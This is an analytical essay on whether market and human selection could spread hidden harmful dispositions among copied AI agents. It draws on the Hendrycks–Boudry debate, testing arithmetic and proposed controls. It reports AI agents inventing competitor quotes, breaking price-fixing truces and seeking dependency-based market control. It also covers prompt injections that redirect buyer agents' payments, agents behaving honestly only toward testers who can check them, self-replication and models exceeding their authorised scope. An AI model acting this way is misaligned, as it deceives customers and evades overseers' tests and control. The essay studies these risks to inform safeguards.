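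In a vending test in the summer of 2026, Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance and was far from honest. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes, broke 11 truces (Sol broke two and Kimi one) and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway.

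These models differ in skill as well as honesty, so dividing one balance by another would not give the s of deception. Running the same model with and without a strict instruction against lying would give a better estimate, provided the instruction changed nothing else. Another approach is to attribute gains and losses to particular actions, as Business Arena, a benchmark by Pan and colleagues, does. For Opus 5, this could show how much the invented quotes earned and how much the broken truces cost. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer vending simulation, cites the benchmark and notes that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

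There is even less evidence on aggressive acquisition. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it as a wholesale customer so that it could dictate prices, which is closer to hoarding than giving a false quote is. But we can't estimate how much such control earns from a plan in one run. Fable 5 also called price-fixing wrong "even in a simulation" before pursuing it under another name, so it might have behaved differently with a real firm's money.

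### Buyers who can tell the difference

Whether a seller profits from a false claim depends partly on who reads it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which some agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. They gave some businesses manipulative descriptions, such as invented awards, fabricated reviews or warnings of food poisoning at competitors. Other descriptions contained prompt injections, passages written to look like instructions so that the buyer's model will obey them.

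The same descriptions affected buyers very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though a strong prompt injection worked on Gemini in the restaurant market. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send every payment to the manipulative business. Fake awards and reviews also brought it extra payments from the two small models.

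These results come close to a measurement of s, because the same business can have an honest description in one condition and a manipulative one in another. If three equally good restaurants would normally share the payments equally, one that captures all the payments triples its income, so s = 2. If the buyer is Sonnet 4.5, s is about zero. The advantage would therefore disappear if customers switched to a better buying agent, even if the sellers didn't change.

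A buyer that ignores false claims gives liars neither an advantage nor a penalty. Liars would then keep their share of the market and could gain again if weaker buyers arrived.

Deceptive sellers did much worse in *Agent Bazaar*, the simulated used-car market described earlier, where three of them each earned less than a sixth as much as an honest seller. If copying followed revenue, s would be below −0.84, and deceptive sellers would disappear within a few rounds.

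The strongest advantage that Bansal and colleagues found came from answering first, which is unrelated to honesty. Buying agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time. Even in the least extreme case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the first proposal won 60 percent of the time and the third won 13.3 percent. A seller that always answered first would have s = 3.5 relative to one that always answered third. Such a market would strongly select for speed. If hoarders on the trading exchange happened to bid faster than other agents, their speed could matter more than anything they earn from hoarding.

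Most models acting as buyers contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. A market can therefore contain many honest businesses and still give them little advantage over dishonest ones.

### Repeated dealing and reputation

Deceived customers cannot come back and act on the experience in either the bidding arena of Ying and colleagues or Magentic Marketplace. Bansal and colleagues kept Magentic Marketplace static, with no learning from earlier purchases, and they name repeated interaction as a natural extension.

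A simple calculation shows how much reputation could change. Suppose that an honest seller earns 1 unit per round and a deceptive one earns 1 + g. In each round, customers discover the deception with probability q, and the seller then earns nothing for the next k rounds. Over a long period, the deceptive seller averages (1 + g)/(1 + qk) per round, so

s = (1 + g)/(1 + qk) − 1

Deception is favored only if its advantage, g, is greater than qk, where q is the share of deceptions customers discover and k is the number of rounds of business a discovered seller loses. Qwen's nine unfamiliar scenarios suggest a g of 0.5. With that advantage and a discovery rate of 5 percent, s is 0.43 if a discovered seller loses one round, zero if it loses ten, and −0.57 if it loses fifty. Selection can therefore favor or oppose the same deception, depending on how long customers remember it.

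The penalty depends on sellers keeping their names. If a seller can register under a new name each time it is caught, k becomes very small. In the summer Arena runs, the agents wrote to one another under pseudonyms, which would make it harder for them to tell who had broken the last truce.

Copying creates a similar gap that human sellers don't have. A bad rating attaches to one firm's agent, so when another firm copies that agent, the copy has the same disposition but a clean record. A fast-growing lineage always contains many recent copies that nobody has caught yet, which keeps its average earnings above the formula's long-run figure. Reputation would work better against the lineage if ratings followed the fine-tune or scaffold from firm to firm, but buyers would need to know which variant they are dealing with, and records of descent are currently too incomplete for that.

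Reputation also favours some kinds of liars over others. Suppose that one buyer in five can check a seller's claims and always does, that a seller meets one buyer per round, and that a seller caught lying loses ten rounds of business. A seller that lies to everyone has q = 0.2 and s = −0.5. A seller that lies only to buyers who can't check is never caught, gains 0.5 in four rounds out of five, and has s = 0.4. Checks by some buyers would therefore remove the first kind of seller but let the second spread. Testing is also more likely to miss the second kind, because it would behave honestly towards a tester who can check its claims.

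## Whether human choice would remove such traits: the argument and the record

People can refuse to copy an agent whose behaviour they dislike, even if it earns more than the others. Dog breeders similarly refuse to breed a dog that bites, even if it hunts well. AI safety researchers, philosophers and biologists have argued since 2023 about whether such choices would keep harmful traits out of AI systems. Most of the argument concerns selfishness in general, and only some of it applies to hidden dispositions.

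### Competition or domestication

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, started the dispute in 2023 by arguing that competition among firms already selects for selfish AI. He calls an AI system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. He argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and that natural selection usually favours selfish organisms, with cooperation evolving only in special circumstances. He expects firms to do better than cautious rivals if they give their AI more freedom, and the most selfish systems to spread as a result.

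One of Hendrycks's examples resembles the hoarder. An agent ordered only to avoid getting caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and it can also break the law when that pays and nobody would notice. It may rarely do so, but it gains each time. Hendrycks also expects that if a few systems in a large population can hide their misbehaviour, people will shut them down less often, so this ability will become more common.

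In 2025, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI is domesticated. They agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they accuse him of changing the meaning of natural selection halfway through his argument. His premises need only the broad meaning, which includes deliberate breeding, but his conclusion needs blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Breeding can have the opposite result. Many dogs are meek and obedient because people killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding.

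Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Humans decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing without human control. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. They do not claim that domestication makes AI safe, since an army could breed AI weapons to be lethal, much as people have bred fighting dogs. Their reassurance therefore depends on humans controlling copying and on those humans preferring docile systems.

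To support the claim about preferences, Boudry and Friederich describe industries that became safer while firms competed. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline.

Owners on the trading exchange have different incentives from airlines. An unsafe airline harms its own passengers, who can switch to another airline, whereas a hoarding agent earns money for its owner and makes other firms pay more for computing time. The owner could therefore discover the hoarding and decide to keep the agent. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can produce results that no firm intended, but they deny that this is blind selection or that it must favour selfishness.

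They also expect natural selection to have less influence on AI because firms borrow features from one another, which mixes their lineages. But borrowing could also help a rare disposition spread, since a firm that adopts a rival's whole scaffold may bring hoarding into a lineage that never had it.

### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues joined the dispute in April 2026 by distinguishing breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. Their distinction resembles the one between domesticated and feral animals, but they consider the domestication argument too reassuring. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their main objections.

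They object that the argument assumes central control over copying. People can copy and modify open-weight models and agent templates cheaply, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. In their words, this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement, criminals for offensive ability, and markets for speed of release. These later stages of selection can bring back traits the developer removed.

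Boudry answers that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced dog breeds and medieval crops without a central plan, and often without thinking about it. Someone who breeds an AI system for fraud is also choosing its traits, so the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive. He adds that when breeders want different things, AI systems are less likely to converge on one type.

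That last argument works if the breeders' criteria differ. If every owner on the exchange chose agents on grounds unrelated to hoarding, some would happen to copy hoarders more often and others less often, and the average s would be close to zero. But firms in a market share one criterion, because they all want agents that earn money. Suppose half the owners choose which agents to copy by their earnings, which gives hoarders an s of 0.1 among them, and the other half choose on unrelated grounds. If all owners draw on the same pool of agents, the average s is about 0.05. Starting from 1 in 10,000, hoarders would need 189 rounds instead of 97 to reach half the population, but they would still spread.

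*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Quillette's version of Boudry's essay, argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. A market can separate the two, because owners control the copying but prices determine which agents look worth copying.

Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a process between deliberate breeding and natural selection, in which people favour certain animals without intending to change the breed. Owners who copy their highest-earning agents, and so multiply hoarders without knowing it, would be unconscious selectors. Boudry's account of breeding includes such decisions, so the hypothesis could be true even if he is right that AI remains domesticated. Whether owners can see hoarding and would give up income to stop it matters more than whether the exchange counts as a breeder or an ecosystem scenario.

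The two sides also disagree about current research such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites coding agents and success on coding benchmarks largely determines which of them have offspring. Müller and colleagues think such methods are moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that humans chose the benchmarks, so the process is more like breeding corn.

Which traits spread depends on who or what produces the variants, as well as on who sets the benchmark. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) separates the two roles. Humans decide, at least at first, which AI systems get computing resources and therefore multiply, while the systems' own programs determine how the next versions differ. In Price's equation, humans would then control the selection term but not the transmission term. If AI systems wrote most of their successors,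 their rewriting could make a disposition common even though no breeder had favoured it.

Müller and colleagues raise another difference between AI and livestock. Farmers select for milk or fur, which has little effect on whether they can control the animal. Developers, however, select AI for greater cognitive ability, the same advantage that lets humans control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs far surpass the best human players but have not become harder to control. In his view, a desire for dominance has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

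The experiments on emergent misalignment weaken that claim, because a single round of narrow fine-tuning gave some models broad undesirable dispositions that nobody had programmed. Such misbehaviour isn't the same as a lasting desire for dominance, so the experiments don't refute Boudry on that trait.

### What a breeder can see

Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. Darwin meant to show how much more natural selection could achieve than breeding. But because breeders can select only on traits they can see, breeding is also a weak protection against hidden dispositions.

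For most of history, breeders knew nothing about genes, and their experiments sometimes went wrong. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that became poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated. They compare today's AI development to breeding before genetics was understood, since engineers barely understand how AI works. They conclude that this ignorance is a real safety problem but does not make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

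Before it is unmasked, a hidden disposition can persist without selection favouring it, because a breeder who cannot see it has no reason to remove its carriers. When it does start to show, an owner may notice the higher earnings before their source. People who fell ill after eating a poisonous potato could suspect the potato, but when hoarding drives up the price of computing time, the strangers who pay more may have no idea which agents are responsible.

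In a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Boudry wrote that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close AI is to dangerous Darwinian evolution. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), they answered that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will inevitably judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", meaning what the systems do. Such tests can miss a catastrophic failure if it is rare. They add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse.

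Their letter contains no data on how often tests miss such failures. The fine-tuned models described earlier are better evidence, since some of them often gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained a cue but almost never did without it.

A short calculation shows how much testing an owner would need. The owner runs n test cases on each agent in every round and deletes any agent that hoards in one of them. If a hoarder reveals itself in a fraction e of cases, and the cases are independent, it survives with probability (1 − e)^n. Hoarding declines if (1 + s)(1 − e)^n is less than 1, which requires

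n > ln(1 + s) / ln(1/(1 − e))

| Share of test cases in which a hoarder reveals itself (e) | Cases needed at s = 0.1 | Cases needed at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96 | 406 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 9,500 | about 40,500 |
| Never | No number is enough | No number is enough |

An owner can run an agent through thousands of test cases, and so can control even a disposition that shows only rarely. Rare expression in the market would also slow the disposition's spread. But if the tests never create the condition that brings out hoarding, or if the agent recognises every test and behaves well, more tests of the same kind will not reveal it. Owners would do better to test under more varied conditions.

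Müller and colleagues wrote in April that AI systems already show deceptive ability and hidden triggers that survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry considers it too early to call this deception, because a language model continues the kind of text it finds in its prompt, so a prompt about a rogue AI will produce text that suits a rogue AI. He also argues that deception currently reduces a model's chances of being copied, because developers respond by retraining the model and selecting against the behaviour in later releases.

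That argument applies only to deception that developers have noticed, because they cannot retrain a model against deception they don't know about. The hypothesis also doesn't depend much on whether a model deceives anyone deliberately. The version of GPT-4o that recommended harmful things to a bored user on a fishing trip had a hidden disposition even if it did not intend to mislead.

Boudry and Friederich object more generally that an argument that uses deception to explain selfishness may be circular, because an AI system that hides its selfishness so that humans will not remove it must already be selfish. They add that a genuinely Darwinian account would need selfishness to increase slightly over many generations without the designers ever responding effectively. The charge of circularity is reasonable against the claim that selection creates selfishness out of nothing, but it doesn't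 affect the claim that selection could spread a disposition that a few agents already have.

Ramsey and Tao (2026) dispute a premise that both sides share, that selfishness is what makes agents dangerous. In the trading example, the hoarder may have no interest in its own survival and may buy computing time purely for its owner's benefit. In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, accuracy collapsed although no agent was trying to gain anything by it. Breeders could therefore make every agent obedient and still copy agents that hoard, guess or exaggerate.

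### Four decisions by developers

The argument about what breeders would do can be compared with decisions developers have made, two of which concern OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much, although user ratings had favoured it. Those users were therefore selecting for flattery, which OpenAI then selected against. This fits the claim by Müller and colleagues that different stages of selection can favour different traits. It also supports Boudry's argument, because the company removed the trait despite its popularity.

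The flattery was easier to remove than hoarding would be, because anyone who talked to the model could see it, and because OpenAI ran GPT-4o on its own servers and could replace the update for everyone at once. In the terms of the population models, c was close to 1. A developer that had published the weights could have released a corrected version, but it could not have deleted the copies that other people had downloaded. Even with these advantages, OpenAI did not stop the update before release.

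Later that year, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its service, then restored it after users protested. Users didn't need to copy the model themselves, because the company had a commercial reason to keep them satisfied. The episode shows that a removal rate depends on more than technical control, since a developer that can delete every copy of a model may still keep it to avoid losing customers. It doesn't show which trait kept GPT-4o in use, because users may have valued its style or simply preferred a familiar tool.

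Such a disposition could survive without a hidden plan. If agents that made their users dependent on them were harder to withdraw, they would stay in use longer, and any other disposition they had would persist too, as a correlated response.

The strongest case for human selection is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The company gave up any income from the planned release because of a trait similar to those Hendrycks expects competition to reward. Boudry and Friederich's argument predicts this kind of decision.

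The public record of models that developers held back is a biased sample of the models with undesirable dispositions, because it leaves out those whose dispositions the tests missed. Such a model would pass, and nobody could count it as a failure of testing until it misbehaved. If 10 percent of new models carried a particular disposition and tests caught 80 percent of the carriers, the tests would reduce the share of carriers by more than three quarters, but about 2.2 percent of the models that passed (2 out of 92) would still carry it undetected.

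Retraining a model that fails might remove its tendency to exceed its authority. It might also make the problem worse by suppressing the tendency only in the tests that the developer uses. Tests that the developer did not use during retraining could help to tell these outcomes apart.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, citing competitors. Of the four cases, this one best supports Hendrycks, because competitive pressure changed the standards of a company that selects which traits its AI systems have. A developer that expects its rivals to continue may conclude that pausing would lose it customers without making anyone safer.

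Anthropic changed the conditions under which it would stop development. This is different from selecting selfish AI, because the change alone doesn't show which models Anthropic would release or which traits it would prefer. A firm could continue development and still reject every model that failed its tests. The removal rate would fall only if the firm also released models that it would once have held back.

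OpenAI shelved Astra seven months after Anthropic's decision, so competition had not made it impossible to hold a model back. But all four decisions come from two companies that closely control their most advanced models. They are little evidence of how firms that copy finished agents, or people who modify open-weight models, would choose. Some people who modify open-weight models want the traits the original developers tried to remove, as the demand for derivatives without safety training shows.

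### Controls and the quantities they would change

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues believe that the reproduction of AI systems must remain under absolute and complete central human control. People already hold copies of many open-weight models, so no authority could easily establish such control over them.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose something more gradual. They want regulators to begin with an evolvability assessment, which would ask whether an AI system and its surroundings together form an evolutionary loop. It would examine five properties:

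- whether the system can replicate or start new instances by itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other components persist and pass to later versions
- whether rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or self-modification creates new variants
- whether rewards, benchmarks, market performance or evasion of controls select among them
- whether the system has access to browsers, cloud services, robots or other parts of the outside world

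They consider this urgent because an agent can already revise its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. Ordinary tests of a model's abilities would not show when such agents become a population that selection can change.

The trading exchange would have four of these five properties. Its agents have inheritable prompts and memories, firms fine-tune the agents, earnings determine which ones last, and all of them can trade. It lacks only autonomous replication, because owners copy the agents. An assessment that required all five properties would therefore miss the exchange, although the hypothesis could hold there. To include it, assessors would have to count copying by humans as part of the loop.

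The assessment itself would not slow the spread of hoarding. Its use is to decide which systems need controls that would.

| Control | Quantity it would change | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage records | Removal rate (c), because one discovery identifies related agents | Unrecorded copies and models trained on an agent's output |
| Revocable agent variants | Removal rate (c), for a whole lineage at once | Copies that can run without permission |
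| Limits on self-copying | Number of rounds per year | Copying by owners |
| Market rules | Selection coefficient (s) | Trade outside the regulated market |

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, model merges and other components. Such records could make occasional discoveries much more useful. If owners catch 2 percent of hoarders in each round and remove them one at a time, c is 0.02, well below the 9 percent needed to stop a trait with s = 0.1. But in a lineage of 50 hoarders, owners have a 64 percent chance of catching at least one in a given round (1 − 0.98^50), and in a lineage of 200 the chance is 98 percent. If owners can then use the records to find the rest of the lineage, they can all act together.

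This makes a larger lineage more vulnerable, since owners have more chances to catch a member. It works only if firms share what they find and the records of descent are complete. Current records have large gaps and omit earnings, which researchers would need to estimate s directly.

Being able to revoke agent variants would help firms act on a discovery. Rana and Singh want each variant to carry an identifying digital signature and to be revocable. Suppose hoarders make up half of the population and a withdrawal reaches 99 percent of them. The ratio of hoarders to other agents falls from 1 to 0.01. If owners do nothing else, hoarders recover to half the population after 48 rounds at s = 0.1, or about 11 months of weekly copying, and after 12 rounds at s = 0.5. Withdrawal therefore gives developers time to find the remaining copies and repair the cause, but it does not by itself prevent hoarding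 from returning.

Limits on self-copying address how often agents are copied instead. Rana and Singh would prohibit agents from acquiring cloud resources or deploying themselves without supervision. With weekly copying, a trait with s = 0.1 takes 1.9 years to rise from 1 in 10,000 to one half. If agents copied themselves every hour, it would take about four days, and no committee of owners could review each round.

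Some experiments support the concern. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite work in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to, and other work in which language models exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies of themselves. They say these abilities did not evolve but could allow a change to an ecosystem scenario. Limits on self-copying would prevent that change but would not affect the slower route, in which owners copy hoarding agents because those agents earn more.

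Market rules could affect that route by changing how much hoarders earn. Tomašev and colleagues discuss auctions that allocate resources fairly among AI agents, and infrastructure for trust and accountability. A simple rule for the exchange would be a fee on unused computing time. If ordinary agents earn 100 units per round and hoarders earn 110, a fee that costs hoarders 8 units per round reduces s from 0.1 to 0.02, assuming owners copy agents in proportion to earnings. The time hoarders take to grow from 1 in 10,000 agents to half the population then rises from 97 to 465 rounds. With a fee of 12 units, s is −0.02 and hoarding becomes less common.

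A fee has an unusual advantage against a hidden disposition, because the exchange would only need to measure holdings and wouldn't have to identify the agents that would hoard under other conditions. But a hospital that keeps spare computing time for emergencies would pay the same fee as a speculator. A fee that exactly cancelled the profit from hoarding would also leave carriers in the population. If the exchange later abolished the fee, they could start to spread again from whatever frequency they had reached.

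### When removal misses some carriers

Müller and colleagues argue that attempts to control evolvable AI will select for the ability to escape control, unless the attempts are completely effective. Boudry quotes their comparison with antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply.

Suppose, for example, that a population of 10,000 agents includes 100 hoarders with s = 0.1. Of these, 99 hoard openly, so owners catch them at a rate of 20 percent per round. The other hoards more selectively, and owners would catch it or any of its copies at a rate of only 2 percent per round. Relative to the number of ordinary agents, the number of open hoarders falls by 12 percent per round (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88), while the number of selective hoarders grows by 7.8 percent (1.1 × 0.98 = 1.078).

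| Round | Open hoarders | Selective hoarders | All hoarders per 9,900 ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 25 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 61 | Almost none | 98 | 98 |
| 123 | Almost none | About 10,300 | About 10,300 |

Over the first 25 rounds, owners would see hoarding fall by almost 90 percent and might conclude that their policy was working. By round 61 there would be about as many hoarders as at the start, but nearly all would be the kind that owners seldom catch. By round 123 they would be the majority.

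The policy would still slow the spread of hoarding. Without removal, hoarders starting at 1 percent would reach half the population after 48 rounds. Incomplete removal delays this by about 75 rounds, though it also changes which hoarders succeed. The table also leaves out chance. If there is one selective hoarder at the start and the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, its lineage has only about a 14 percent chance of surviving for long. In most populations, then, the policy would eliminate hoarding unless new selective variants arose later.

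By the same arithmetic, the claim that control must be completely effective is too strong. Owners only have to remove more than s/(1 + s) of the hardest-to-catch carriers each round. If they caught 10 percent of selective hoarders per round instead of 2 percent, the selective hoarders' growth factor would be 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and both kinds would decline. A high average removal rate is not enough, because owners in the example began by catching nearly 20 percent of all hoarders, yet selective hoarders still spread because only 2 percent of them were caught per round.

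Boudry accepts that if AI systems escaped and reproduced by themselves, efforts to control them could favor the ones that evade control, and he thinks such an escape is likely at some point. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. Well-behaved AI systems would help find the others. The comparison is less reassuring for hoarding on the exchange, because the owner of a profitable agent that hoards may want to keep it, whereas people usually want viruses removed from their computers.

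Müller and colleagues reply that the stakes are too high to rely on such expectations. They invoke the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration by saying that society should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. But the declaration still requires measures to be cost-effective, and a worst case alone cannot show whether a control meets that requirement. The two sides are closer on policy, since Boudry also supports their safety measures against self-replicating AI and thinks that self-replicating agents should probably be banned.

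Owners could combine tests for the same reason that doctors often combine drugs, which is that a microbe that resists one drug may not resist the other. If 1 in 100 hoarders escapes each of two tests, and escaping one makes a hoarder no more likely to escape the other, only 1 in 10,000 escapes both. In a population with 100 hoarders, there would be about a 99 percent chance that none could escape both tests. An audit of an agent's holdings and an examination of its internal activity might come close to being independent in this way, because they detect different signs. Two behavioural tests that both leave out the triggering condition would not be independent, because a hoarder that passed one would also pass the other.
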